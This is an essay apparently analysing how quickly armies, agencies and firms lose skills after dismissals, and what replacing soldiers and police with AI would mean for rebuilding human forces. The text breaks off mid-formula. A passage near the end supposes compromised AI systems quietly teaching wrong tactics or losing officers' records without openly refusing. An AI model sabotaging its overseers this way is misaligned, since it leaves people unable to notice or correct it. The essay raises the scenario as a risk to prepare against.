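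A rule barred the FAA from hiring thousands of available trained controllers, and their skills went unused for 12 years. Britain scrapped its patrol aircraft in 2010 and let most of its crews go, but kept 33 airmen in practice by placing them in allied squadrons. The German army, by contrast, had kept its cadre in its own regiments after 1919. Britain's approach depended on four friendly countries that still flew crewed patrol aircraft and were willing to take its airmen. Turkey could not count on such help, as the United States refused to train its pilots after 2016.

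## How fast people and organisations forget: the measurements

The American air traffic controllers who got their jobs back needed four to six months to requalify after up to three and a half years away. They had evidently lost some of their skill but kept a good deal of it. One case cannot show how quickly people lose skills or how much the loss varies between jobs. Psychologists have measured forgetting in individuals since the 19th century. Economists began trying to measure it in whole organisations much later, and they still disagree about how large it is.

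### What individuals lose

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), by the psychologists Corey Tatel and Phillip Ackerman, combines 1,344 results from 457 reports. It covers skills that people show by physically doing something. Tatel's 2023 dissertation, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, on which the article is based, gives the example of an anaesthetist inserting a breathing tube, rather than just reciting the steps correctly.

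Each result compares a group's performance at the end of training with its performance after a period without practice. The original studies used many different tests, so Tatel and Ackerman converted every change into standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread. Psychologists call the converted change d. Suppose soldiers finishing a rifle course average 30 hits out of 40, with a standard deviation of five. If they average 25 hits a year later, d is −1.

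Tatel and Ackerman estimated that the loss grew with each extra month of the gap, by 0.08 standard deviations on tests of accuracy and by 0.06 on tests of speed or tests that combined the two. Over a year, the loss in accuracy would grow by 0.96, which would take the soldiers in the example from 30 hits to about 25. People lost half their training gains after about six and a half months on tests of accuracy, 13 months on tests of speed and 11 months on combined tests.

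The standard earlier estimate was higher. Winfred Arthur and colleagues reviewed 53 articles in 1998 and found a d of −1.4 after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would then do worse than about 92% of people who had just finished training, compared with about 83% after a year at the newer rate of 0.96.

These estimates are closer than they look. At 0.08 a month, a loss of 1.4 would take about 17.5 months, which is within the range Arthur's figure covers, since it includes every gap longer than a year. His review also included mental tasks, which faded faster than physical ones. The newer figures are the better guide to physical skills because they draw on far more studies, including many from medicine that followed people for years.

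Accuracy faded faster than speed in both reviews, although Bodilly, Fernandez and colleagues (1986), in a RAND study of the training of former soldiers, had thought speed was more perishable. People can trade one for the other. A nurse who is out of practice, for example, may still do a procedure correctly by doing it slowly. Tatel and Ackerman warn that a study measuring only accuracy would miss the loss of speed, and that people relearn during testing, so a test with several attempts can make the loss look too small.

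The type of task, its complexity, the instructions people receive and occasional practice during the gap may all affect how fast a skill fades. Occasional practice would help to explain the success of Britain's Seedcorn crews. People who stay in their jobs can also fall out of practice if a machine does the task for them. Tatel and Ackerman describe all of these effects as possible rather than established.

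Their monthly rates may overstate how fast experienced people forget. At a constant 0.08 a month, all gains in accuracy would be lost after 13 months, and Tatel's dissertation gives a range of one to two and a half years for the complete loss of initial gains. This is believable for somebody who took a short course. Tatel cites a study in which only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in it. A sergeant who has cleared jammed rifles for 15 years has practised far more than passing a test requires, and would probably forget more slowly.

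### The soldiers called back in 1991

In January 1991, during the Gulf War, the US Army recalled part of its Individual Ready Reserve, a pool of people who have usually finished active service but can still be called up. Most get no training while in the pool. The army recalled only people who had joined the pool within the previous 12 months, and about half of those. The army had never recalled such people involuntarily before, so its research institute sent teams to study them.

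Robert Wisher led the broadest of these studies. *The Mobilization of Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) Infantrymen During Operation DESERT STORM* (Evans, 1992) summarises its results. Wisher's team had records on 17,306 soldiers who reported for duty and test scores for 6,390. Job knowledge, measured by written tests, faded mostly in the first six months, while skill with weapons faded mostly after ten months. Tank crews and combat engineers forgot more than infantrymen, mechanics and supply soldiers.

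Of everything the team examined, soldiers' scores on skill tests taken while still serving best predicted how much skill they retained. Soldiers were also good judges of how much they had forgotten. An army recalling people in a hurry could therefore get useful information from old test scores, if it still had them, and from asking the soldiers themselves.

Terry, Evans and colleagues (1992), in *The Mobilization of Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) Infantrymen During Operation Desert Storm*, surveyed 2,641 infantrymen at Fort Benning, Georgia. On average, they had served for about three years and been out for six months. After refresher training, they qualified with their weapons at least as well as companies of new soldiers training at the same time. Evans followed one company of 241 men through the whole process and saw little sign that the men had lost their basic skills.

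Those weapons scores came after the planned training, so they are little guide to how well the men would have shot on arrival. Physical fitness was worse. When two companies took the army's fitness test without preparation, 51% of one and 66% of the other passed all of it.

Evans found that the time a man had spent in the reserve was generally unrelated to his performance. But almost all the men had been out for a similar, short time, so the study could not have detected a loss that takes years. Men who had come straight from an active unit did better than the others, and people did a task better if they had practised it recently or often.

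About 60% of the infantrymen surveyed were unhappy about their recall. About half were in college, and three-quarters had civilian jobs. Three-quarters also wanted to return to their old units, which is possible only if those units still exist. Unlike Turkey's former pilots, these men were returning to a government that had not purged their colleagues.

### How much faster it is to relearn

The US Army had recalled the soldiers who left most recently first because it assumed that those who had been out longer would need more retraining. Wisher, Kern and colleagues (1994), in *Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve*, pointed out that there was little evidence for this assumption. A person might forget a lot and still relearn it quickly.

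They tested the assumption during a mobilisation exercise in 1993, with 126 volunteers who had left active duty between seven months and more than ten years earlier. Ninety-nine were combat engineers, who lay and clear mines, build bridges and blow up obstacles. The volunteers took written tests before and after five days of training. Instructors also had the engineers perform 18 tasks, each immediately after practising it.

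Time away had no systematic effect on people's first test results, how much they improved or how well they did the practical tasks. Aptitude and earlier service mattered more. After the five days, 75% of the engineers who had served a full tour reached the pass mark of 70%, compared with 53% of those who had done only initial training. Among people in the upper half of the army's aptitude test, 93% passed, compared with 47% of the others.

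This is encouraging for a government that wants its old soldiers back after several years, but the test was easy in some respects. Everybody had volunteered, and Wisher and colleagues acknowledge that a soldier who performs a task once, just after watching an instructor, may have forgotten it minutes later. They also say their findings apply only to step-by-step skills. Even so, they thought the army could safely look for quick relearners among people who had been out for up to three years.

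Psychologists measure the benefit of earlier learning as savings, the share of the original learning time that a person no longer needs when relearning. Hermann Ebbinghaus invented the measure in 1885, using himself as the subject. A month after memorising lists of meaningless syllables, he could relearn them in about a fifth less time. Soldiers and controllers save much more, probably because they understood what they learned and used it for years.

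In the early 1990s, the American army planned about two weeks of retraining for soldiers who had left recently and about four weeks for other former soldiers. Training a former soldier for a new specialty could take several months. If it took three, returning to the old specialty would save about 70% to 85% of the time. Air traffic controllers reinstated in the early 1980s saved a similar share, between 83% and 89%. By the mid-1990s, more than a decade after their strike, the saving had fallen to about half.

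None of these are experimental measurements. The army's figures are planned course lengths, and not all of the experienced controllers of the 1990s were returning strikers. But they suggest that savings remain large for several years and are still useful after ten or more. The 1993 findings apply most directly to privates and constables, whose work includes many drills such as handling weapons, giving first aid and using a radio. None of these studies tested whether a former major could still run a battalion's operations.

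### A formula for organisational forgetting

An organisation can forget even if none of its members do, because the people who know something may leave without passing it on. Economists usually study this in factories, where the cost of each unit falls as workers and managers gain experience. In the simplest version of this learning curve, experience is everything the factory has ever produced, and it never fades. A version with forgetting uses the formula

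K(t) = d × K(t−1) + q(t−1)

Here K(t) is the factory's stock of experience at the start of month t, q(t−1) is the number of units it made in the previous month, and d is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If d is 1, no experience is lost. This d is unrelated to the psychologists' d.

Suppose a shipyard with experience worth 100 ships stops building for a year, so that q is zero. If d is 0.75, the yard has 75 ships' worth of experience after one month, 56 after two, 42 after three and about 3 after twelve. If d is 0.96, it has 96, 92, 88 and about 61.

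| Months without production | Experience left if d = 0.75 | Experience left if d = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 42 | 88 |
| 6 | 18 | 78 |
| 12 | 3 | 61 |

The effect on the work depends on how steep the learning curve is. If each doubling of experience cuts the hours needed for a ship by 20%, a common rule of thumb in manufacturing, the yard with 61% of its experience left would need about 17% more hours for its next ship than before the stoppage. With 3% left, it would need about three times as many hours as before the stoppage.

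By the same formula, the yard would have to build 25 ships a month to keep its experience at 100 ships if d is 0.75, but only four if d is 0.96. Similarly, if an army forgets quickly, a small cadre that exercises a few times a year will lose most of what the larger force knew.

### Ships and airliners

Economists first estimated d from the Liberty ships, about 2,700 nearly identical cargo ships built during the Second World War by American yards that kept detailed records. In 1990, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple found that recent output predicted a yard's productivity much better than its total output to date, and concluded that the yards were forgetting quickly. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an essay that draws on the work of César Hidalgo, gives their estimate as 15% to 25% a month, which would leave between 3% and 14% of a yard's knowledge after a year.

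Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the original records in the US National Archives and found much less forgetting. He could allow for changes in what each yard was building. A yard that switches to a different kind of ship needs more hours for a while, which can look like forgetting in a simpler analysis. He concluded that the rate of forgetting "may well be zero".

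The same essay puts Thompson's estimate at 3% to 6% a month and says that an idle yard would therefore lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right at 6% a month, but at 3% it would take almost two years.

The best-known peacetime estimate comes from Lanier Benkard's 2000 study of the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, an airliner built between the late 1960s and the early 1980s. Lockheed cut production sharply in the mid-1970s, and the labour needed for each aircraft rose instead of falling. Benkard estimated that the company lost about 4% of its experience each month, leaving about 61% after a year.

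Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski later argued that production disruptions, rather than forgetting, explained most of this. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes their work for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. As economists at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s, Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed the costs of its MD-80 airliner. They knew that production could slow down because, for example, parts ran short or an airline with a grounded aircraft demanded a component from one still on the assembly line. Once they allowed for parts shortages, strikes and grounded aircraft, their model explained the MD-80's costs closely without any organisational forgetting. Forgetting also played a smaller role when they applied the model to Lockheed, although they had to estimate that company's parts shortages indirectly.

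They also looked at strikes, when production workers were away from the line. Costs at both companies rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. Kleiner and his colleagues thought the strikers had got a little rusty, but the organisation had forgotten almost nothing because supervisors and managers had kept working on the line in their place.

This is good evidence against rapid forgetting in an aircraft company, but weaker evidence against it in a dissolved army. The airliner plants kept their supervisors, as the American air traffic system did in 1981, whereas Order 2 dismissed Iraq's colonels and sergeants along with its privates. The low estimates of forgetting in factories therefore apply better to a purge that spares the middle ranks than to a dissolution.

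Armies and police forces also differ from factories in that nobody can count how much security they produce. Economists can estimate d for a shipyard from the number of ships it built and the hours that went into them, but there is no reliable way to estimate it for an army from its own records.

### Ambulance crews who left and ambulance crews who stayed

Ambulance work is closer to policing. Crews work in pairs, answer unpredictable calls, and need to know the local roads and stay calm around frightened people. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) covers every ambulance run for an injury in Mississippi, using records of about 613,000 runs between 1991 and 2005. It measures performance by the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at a hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. Dispatchers sent the nearest suitable ambulance that was free, so experienced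 crews were unlikely to look faster just because they got easier cases.

When they treated each ambulance company as a single unit, as the factory studies do, they found it kept about 70% of its experience from one quarter to the next and about 25% over a full year. The table compares this with the estimates for ships and airliners, assuming no new experience comes in.

| Estimate | Loss per month | Left after a year |
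|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, Argote and colleagues | 15–25% | 3–14% |
| Liberty ships, Thompson, as the essay reports | 3–6% | 48–69% |
| Lockheed L-1011, Benkard | about 4% | 61% |
| Mississippi ambulance companies, David and Brachet | about 11% | 24% |

David and Brachet's data identified the paramedic on each run, so they could separate the experience of people who still worked for a company from that of people who had left, which the factory studies could not do. Each quarter, the company kept 77% of the experience of people who stayed but only 37% of the experience of people who left. After a year at those rates, about 35% of the experience of people who stayed would remain, and about 2% of the experience of people who left.

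They attribute about 62% of a company's forgetting to staff turnover and 38% to individuals' skills fading, so keeping people in the organisation matters more than refresher training, at least in a job with high turnover. The 2% figure is the closest we have to a measurement of what a force would keep if everybody left. It may be too high for a dissolution, because paramedics who resigned left behind colleagues who had worked with them and picked up some of their methods.

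However, the 2% measures only what the former employer can still use. The paramedics who left may have remembered their work well, particularly if they joined another ambulance company, and would have brought some of that experience back if they had returned. This helps explain why recalling former staff can restore so much so quickly.

The losses also affected performance less than the percentages suggest. A paramedic with 50% more experience got patients to hospital only about 40 seconds sooner. By David and Brachet's estimates, a paramedic who lost three-quarters of his experience would take about two minutes longer on a typical run. Each additional day since a paramedic's last injury call added about one second. A company could forget most of what it knew and still provide a tolerable service, though two minutes could matter greatly to a badly injured patient.

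Practice at related work did not clearly help. Paramedics who had handled more medical emergencies, such as strokes and heart attacks, were no faster at handling injuries in most versions of the analysis. A dismissed policeman who spends five years as a security guard may keep less of his police skill than his employment history suggests.

Ambulance times don't measure much of what the police need to know. Patients generally want the ambulance to come, but a detective often depends on people who would rather not talk to him. He has to know which of them is lying and which will pass on a rumour if he asks in private. Those contacts may move away, die or come to find talking to the police dangerous. A refresher course can restore a policeman's shooting skills but not his lost informants. None of these studies measured how fast such networks disappear.

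### Why written instructions are not enough

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, examines a hard test of whether a government can protect its institutions' knowledge by writing everything down. The American weapons laboratories had decades of reports, drawings, computer programs and test results, with plenty of money and good reason to preserve them. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed people who had designed the weapons about how they did it.

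The designers relied heavily on computer programs that simulate a nuclear explosion. These programs simplify the physics, so the designers had to judge when to trust them, and whether a small change to a tested design was harmless or might ruin it. They had learned this judgement by working under older colleagues and by seeing their own predictions succeed or fail in nuclear tests. They could explain some of it but not reduce it to rules. The United States stopped testing in 1992, and some of them worried that their successors would never find out how good their own judgement was.

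MacKenzie and Spinardi also inferred from the spread of nuclear weapons that each country had to redevelop much of the skill for itself. If designs and data were enough, every later country should have needed less time than the Manhattan Project, which took about three years. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still needed four years after it began its full-scale effort in 1945. Britain took more than five years from its decision in January 1947 to its first test, even though it had sent scientists to Los Alamos during the war.

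Other explanations are possible. Both countries also had to mine or buy uranium and build reactors, and Britain spent far less than the United States had. There is also some contrary evidence. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design in about three years. But they never had to build it, and much of the tacit skill lies in making the parts.

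A later case supports MacKenzie and Spinardi more directly. Around 2000 the United States needed to make more of a secret material, code-named Fogbank, for its W76 warhead. The GAO reported in 2009 that the responsible agency no longer knew how to make it, because it had kept few records and almost all of the experienced staff had left. Engineers eventually found that the original process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, which modern purification removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even thorough notes would have left it out.

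MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if a whole generation stopped designing nuclear weapons, the next would have to reinvent the skill, though old documents and the knowledge that it can be done would help considerably. An army that lost all its officers would be in a similar position. Its new officers could read the manuals, but they would have to work out for themselves when a manual was wrong.

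This comparison is more useful for command than the monthly rates of skill loss. Officers' work is largely mental, and Arthur's finding that mental tasks fade faster would suggest that commanders forget quickly. But Wisher and colleagues cite research showing that people retain classroom knowledge well for up to several years, and they think that a person who understands how a job works can use that understanding to rebuild a lost skill. A colonel with 20 years' service understands a great deal about the job. There are no measurements of former commanders to show which argument is right.

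Former commanders can also fall behind without forgetting anything, as the German veterans recalled to service in the 1930s had. Their refresher training has to include things they never knew, so it takes longer than measurements of how quickly soldiers relearn drills would suggest.

CNA notes that when sailors forget what they learned in initial training, senior personnel have to spend more time teaching them on the job. A working navy can spare that time more easily than a force that has just started to rebuild.

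## What changes when machines take over the work

The governments in the earlier cases soon felt the loss of the people they had dismissed, because nobody else could do all of their work. If AI systems took over the work of soldiers and police, a ruler might not notice the loss for years. No government has yet replaced a whole army or police force with machines, so the evidence comes from armies that use some robots and from doctors, programmers and students who work with AI. Applying it to soldiers and police requires considerable inference.

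### Robots at war and on traffic duty in 2026

Ukraine probably used ground robots more than any other country. Its robots had carried out more than 100,000 front-line missions by 20 August 2026, according to Bidochko's *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026). UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports more than 25,000 missions in August alone. Ukrainian firms delivered 15,000 ground robots in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024, according to Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*.

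Most of these robots carried things. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, Bidochko reports, about 95% of robot tasks were supply runs or evacuations, and only 2% were combat. The brigade said robots now evacuated all its wounded and dead from the battlefield. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), robots handled about 80% of Ukraine's front-line logistics. That figure is probably too high for the whole army, since EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* traces it to a battalion commander describing one corps.

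Armed robots were rarer, but Ukraine was trying them in larger groups. In early November, Russian sources said that 28 had attacked near Lyman, in eastern Ukraine, according to Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Eighteen carried anti-tank weapons, two carried grenade launchers and eight were meant to blow themselves up. According to Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, no soldiers took part and Russian drones defeated the attack.

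People still controlled nearly all of these machines. Bidochko reports an estimate from the head of one robotics company that at most 1% of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Each extra drone usually needs another operator. Navigation was improving, though. In late November, Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, described a robot that drove almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering. Soldiers had scanned the route beforehand, and a crew watched for mines and Russian drones. Days later, Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, reported a longer mission, which the manufacturer called a world first.

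Police robots did much less. The Chinese city of Hangzhou put 15 on traffic duty in May 2026 (Popa, *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*, 2026). They can direct cars and warn riders without helmets, but they carry no guns and cannot arrest anyone (AsiaOne, *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers*, 2026). In the United States, journalists at Proof News found at least 21 deployments of security robots in ten years (Iowa Public Radio, *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops*, 2026). That is very few for a country with thousands of police forces.

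### Losing skill while still employed

A dismissed soldier stops practising on a known date, but a soldier who works beside a machine can lose practice gradually while keeping his rank and pay. His commander may not notice, because the machine keeps the results good.

The best-known evidence that this happens comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors use a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

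The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of about a fifth. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 of these examinations, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. But they did not report how long the doctors spent looking, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important omission. The number of advanced adenomas per patient did not change, which is odd if the doctors had become worse at finding growths. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that seasonal differences could explain some of the fall. Another review, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), calls the result a contested first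 signal.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres, so the two countries' levels in the table are not directly comparable.

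| Doctors | Found a growth unaided, before AI | Found a growth unaided, after AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant after Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. They point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the Polish loss may disappear once those doctors stop using AI too. In that case, it would be a lapse of attention more than a loss of skill. It is also possible that the experienced Norwegians never came to rely on the system, since they found no more growths with it than without it.

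Both groups continued to examine patients throughout. A soldier whose whole job is done by a robot gets no practice, so ordinary measurements of forgetting are a better guide to how much skill he will lose than either study. The medical evidence is most relevant to the earlier stage, when people still supervise the machines and commanders assume those people could take over.

Supervisors may also lose the confidence to overrule a machine. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes hospital staff who planned radiotherapy with AI and thought their manual planning and checking had got worse. One physicist admitted he sometimes doubted himself even when he disagreed with the AI. These are mostly people's impressions of their own work, but similar doubt in a police commander could matter a great deal.

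An army could test for this kind of loss. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes giving a new tool to teams in random order and regularly testing everyone without it. It predicts that unaided skill will decline only where the tool reduces learning by enough relative to how fast people forget. An army that introduces robots one brigade at a time could run such a trial fairly cheaply, then check whether extra exercises prevent any decline.

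### Nobody to follow the last recruits

A government that automated gradually would probably stop recruiting before it dismissed anyone, because that is the cheapest and least provocative way to shrink a force. This is a guess about how rulers would behave, but the effects of ending recruitment on the force's ages and ranks can mostly be calculated.

A freeze on recruitment makes a force look better at first, because the average soldier gains a year of experience every year and there are fewer beginners to make mistakes. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar problem in civilian work, where the available data are much better at showing how people use existing skills than whether newcomers are acquiring any. After ten years without recruits, an army on the American promotion timetable would have almost no officers below the rank of major. West Germany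 had a gap like this in the 1950s, but it had millions of veterans to choose from.

A force that shrinks by retirement leaves fewer useful veterans than one that a government dissolves. Bremer dismissed 20-year-old privates along with 50-year-old colonels, and many of those privates remained fit to serve for decades. With retirement, mostly older people leave, and no young recruits replace them, but the people who remain stay in practice and can teach. Gradual automation should therefore do less damage than dissolution in the first few years and more after 20 or 30 years.

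People who leave this way should also be easier to bring back while they are young enough. They have not been humiliated as Iraq's officers were, and a government that pays them a pension knows where they live. American auditors, by contrast, could not trace many of the dismissed air traffic controllers.

Meanwhile, the force's equipment and routines would gradually stop accommodating people. An army that expects no human crews has no reason to buy vehicles with seats or to maintain barracks, field kitchens and a pay office. Some of this has begun on a small scale. A new soldier in Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade may never have to carry a stretcher across open ground, because robots do it.

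Command may change too. Officers in Ukraine's Third Army Corps told Bidochko that robots had cut paperwork and let a captain coordinate units directly, without waiting for approval through the hierarchy. That makes the army faster, but it bypasses the levels of command where majors learn their job.

Lost equipment is easier to replace than lost leaders, as long as somebody can supply it. West Germany's first volunteers used surplus American equipment. A ruler whose factories also depended on AI might struggle to replace even rifles and radios.

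### AI as a teacher

AI could also speed up retraining, but that seems to depend on how people use it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, that half averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to a summary by the AI company Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a person most needs when checking a machine's work.

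Programmers who used the assistant to understand the code did much better than those who mostly let it do the work. Shen and Tamkin sorted the users into six patterns. The three that involved more thinking had scores of 65% to 86%, and the other three had scores of 24% to 39%. But there were only 26 users, and they chose their own approach, so some of the difference may reflect how keen they were to learn.

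Using AI for even a few minutes can make people do worse without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fractions to solve, some with an AI assistant that they later removed without warning. In their larger experiment, people who had used AI solved 71% of the problems after losing it, compared with 77% for people who had never had it. Among the AI users, those who had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. The result may show a loss of effort more than of skill, because people are unlikely to forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes and the participants faced no penalty for a wrong answer or a skipped question. A soldier in danger would have more reason to keep trying.

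Other students learned more with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. On tests taken without AI, students who had been free to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most of them had used it for explanations. The few who had it write for them handed in better essays that day, but the essays they wrote without AI a week later were no better than those of students who had never had it.

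*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises an earlier trial with about 1,000 secondary school pupils that showed the same contrast. Pupils with unrestricted AI did 48% better in mathematics practice but 17% worse in the exam. Liu and colleagues note that a version of the AI designed to guide pupils reduced the harm.

There is less evidence about practical skills. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI detection later did better working independently, but the study included only six doctors. Contractor and Reyes also cite a trial in which practice with an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. If the same holds for soldiers, AI would help more with refreshing a recalled major's skills than with training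 a new lieutenant.

None of these trials involved soldiers or police. Two used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the AI of late 2026 should be a much better tutor. It could teach regulations, map reading and maintenance, and run a simulated battle or riot as often as a captain wanted. This would probably shorten courses considerably. It would do less to shorten the years officers spend leading real people, who get tired, misunderstand orders and sometimes refuse them. A simulation can include such behaviour, but nobody has shown that a captain who has practised only on simulated soldiers can command real ones.

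### Records, other employers and mixed forces

An automated force would leave better records than a human one. According to Bidochko, Ukraine's Delta system plans and tracks robot missions, and a separate system called ePoints verifies the completed ones. A future supply officer could see which routes worked, in what weather and under what kind of attack. But because the records describe how machines did the job, the officer could not learn from them how to persuade a frightened driver to make the same journey. The records are also useful only to people who can access them, as the Americans in Baghdad discovered when their own staff controlled what the personnel database would show.

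Former soldiers and police may keep some skills by working elsewhere. Many of Turkey's dismissed pilots flew for airlines, and Britain kept its patrol crews in practice by lending them to allies. Private security firms could employ former policemen, although the Mississippi ambulance study found little benefit from practice at related work. General automation would weaken this protection. An AI able to replace a soldier or a military pilot could probably replace a guard or an airline pilot too, and allied armies might be automating at the same time.

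A force that used both people and machines might need fewer experienced leaders. In Iraq's Counter Terrorism Service, American advisers filled in for many of the missing officers. AI advisers might do the same for a hastily raised police force by planning patrols, drafting orders and answering young sergeants' questions.

So far, robots have created new jobs as well as replacing old ones. Ukraine opened its first school for ground-robot operators in November 2024, and by mid-2026 the defence ministry had certified seven private ones. According to Small Wars Journal, training these operators is harder than it looks. If better software let one person supervise ten robots, an army would need far fewer operators, but it would also have fewer junior posts in which future commanders could learn.

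### Help that depends on the machines

AI tutors, records and advisers could help a ruler rebuild a human army only while the AI works and obeys him. If he wanted human soldiers back for reasons such as cost or public opinion, he would have all of this help. But he would need soldiers most urgently if the machines had failed or turned against him, and how much help remained would then depend on what had gone wrong.

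Some failures would affect the robots but not the AI tutors. Since mid-2026 Russia has been jamming the satellite frequencies that Ukraine uses to control some of its drones and ground robots. A robot that loses its video link can be stranded in a crater, but the jamming doesn't affect a training program on a computer in Kyiv. Because Ukraine still has soldiers, it can also send them in the robot's place, at much greater risk. A government that still has soldiers could use AI to train more people quickly.

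A ruler who lost control of the AI itself would be much worse off. Forethought warns that a whole AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems. The program that taught recruits might then have the same fault as the one that commanded the robots. Without refusing to help, it could teach the wrong tactics or lose the addresses of former officers, and a ruler with no experienced officers left would struggle to notice. No such case has occurred, but a force that keeps its manuals, personnel files and payroll in one system can lose them all together.

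A ruler could prepare for this by keeping printed manuals, paper lists of former officers, and an older AI tutor on computers with no outside connection. People with enough experience to recognise a bad lesson would have to test these regularly. It would be safer to use AI, while it still worked, to keep a cadre of human officers and sergeants in practice. But a ruler who had replaced his soldiers because he feared a coup would have little wish to keep any of them trained and armed.

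## Estimating how the ability to rebuild human enforcement shrinks

The table compares nine cases in which a government dismissed soldiers, officers or skilled crews. Usable units are those that could do at least part of the old job. Experienced leaders are mainly mid-grade leaders, or fully qualified people in the case of controllers and aircrew.

| Case | What the government removed | Who could still return, and when | Cadre or foreign trainers | Time to usable units | Time to experienced leaders |
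|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1919 | All but 100,000 men | Veterans, after up to 17 years | Cadre of 4,000 officers | No gap; over two million men after six years of expansion | Generals at once; planners expected too few officers until 1950 |
| Soviet Union, 1937–38 | About 34,000 officers | A third, by May 1940 | Rest of the army | No gap | Still short in 1941, mostly because of expansion |
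| Germany, 1945 | All armed forces | Millions of veterans, after ten years | American advisers | Training units in two months; full strength in about 13 years | Senior ranks at once; younger age groups short for years |
| Iran, 1979–80 | About 12,000 people, mostly officers | Possibly some pilots, within weeks or months | Rest of the forces | No gap | Unknown |
| US controllers, 1981 | About 11,400 of 17,272 | About 500 by 1985; the rest barred until 1993 | Supervisors, non-strikers, military controllers | Full traffic in under two and a half years | 11–15 years |
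| Iraq, 2003 | Army, intelligence services, Defence Ministry | Thousands of officers, mainly after 2005 | American trainers | Unreliable in 2004; a division could deploy in 2008 | At least 15 years, by a 2008 forecast |
| Britain, 2010 | Patrol aircraft and most crews | 33 airmen stayed in practice | Cadre in allied squadrons | About ten years | No gap for the cadre |
| Turkey, 2016 | More than 300 pilots | Few, despite appeals and compulsion | Rest of the air force | No gap, but too few pilots | Ten years or more |
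| Syria, 2024 | Army and security agencies | Perhaps 3,000 defected officers, within about a year | Rebel factions, Turkish trainers | Infantry at once | 9–11 years for newly trained majors |

Most governments had usable units within five years, or immediately if part of the old force or a rebel army was still serving. Turning new recruits into experienced leaders took 10 to 15 years. Few governments could wait that long, so they filled middle and senior posts with people who had already learned the job in the old force, a cadre or a rebel group.

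West Germany is the main exception. It filled its senior posts quickly after ten years without an army because it had far more veterans than it needed. In Turkey, by contrast, most former pilots refused to return. Britain's ten-year gap had more to do with buying aircraft than with finding crews. The number of years since a dismissal is therefore a poor guide to how hard rebuilding will be, unless we also know how many former leaders there are, how many the new force needs, and how many would return.

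### A formula for the leaders who remain

A simple formula can combine these factors. Suppose a ruler replaces his soldiers and police with AI systems and dismisses P0 experienced leaders. The number he could still bring back after t years is

P(t) = P0 × e^(−λt)

The rate λ (lambda) measures how fast the pool shrinks as people grow too old, die, settle into other careers or become unwilling to serve. If λ is 0.2, the pool loses about 18% of its members each year and halves in about 3.5 years. If λ is 0.08, it loses just under 8% a year and halves in about 8.7 years.

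Let L be the number of leaders the new force needs. If P(t) is at least L, the rebuilding time T is just F, the time a refresher course takes. If P(t) is smaller, the force has to train more leaders, and

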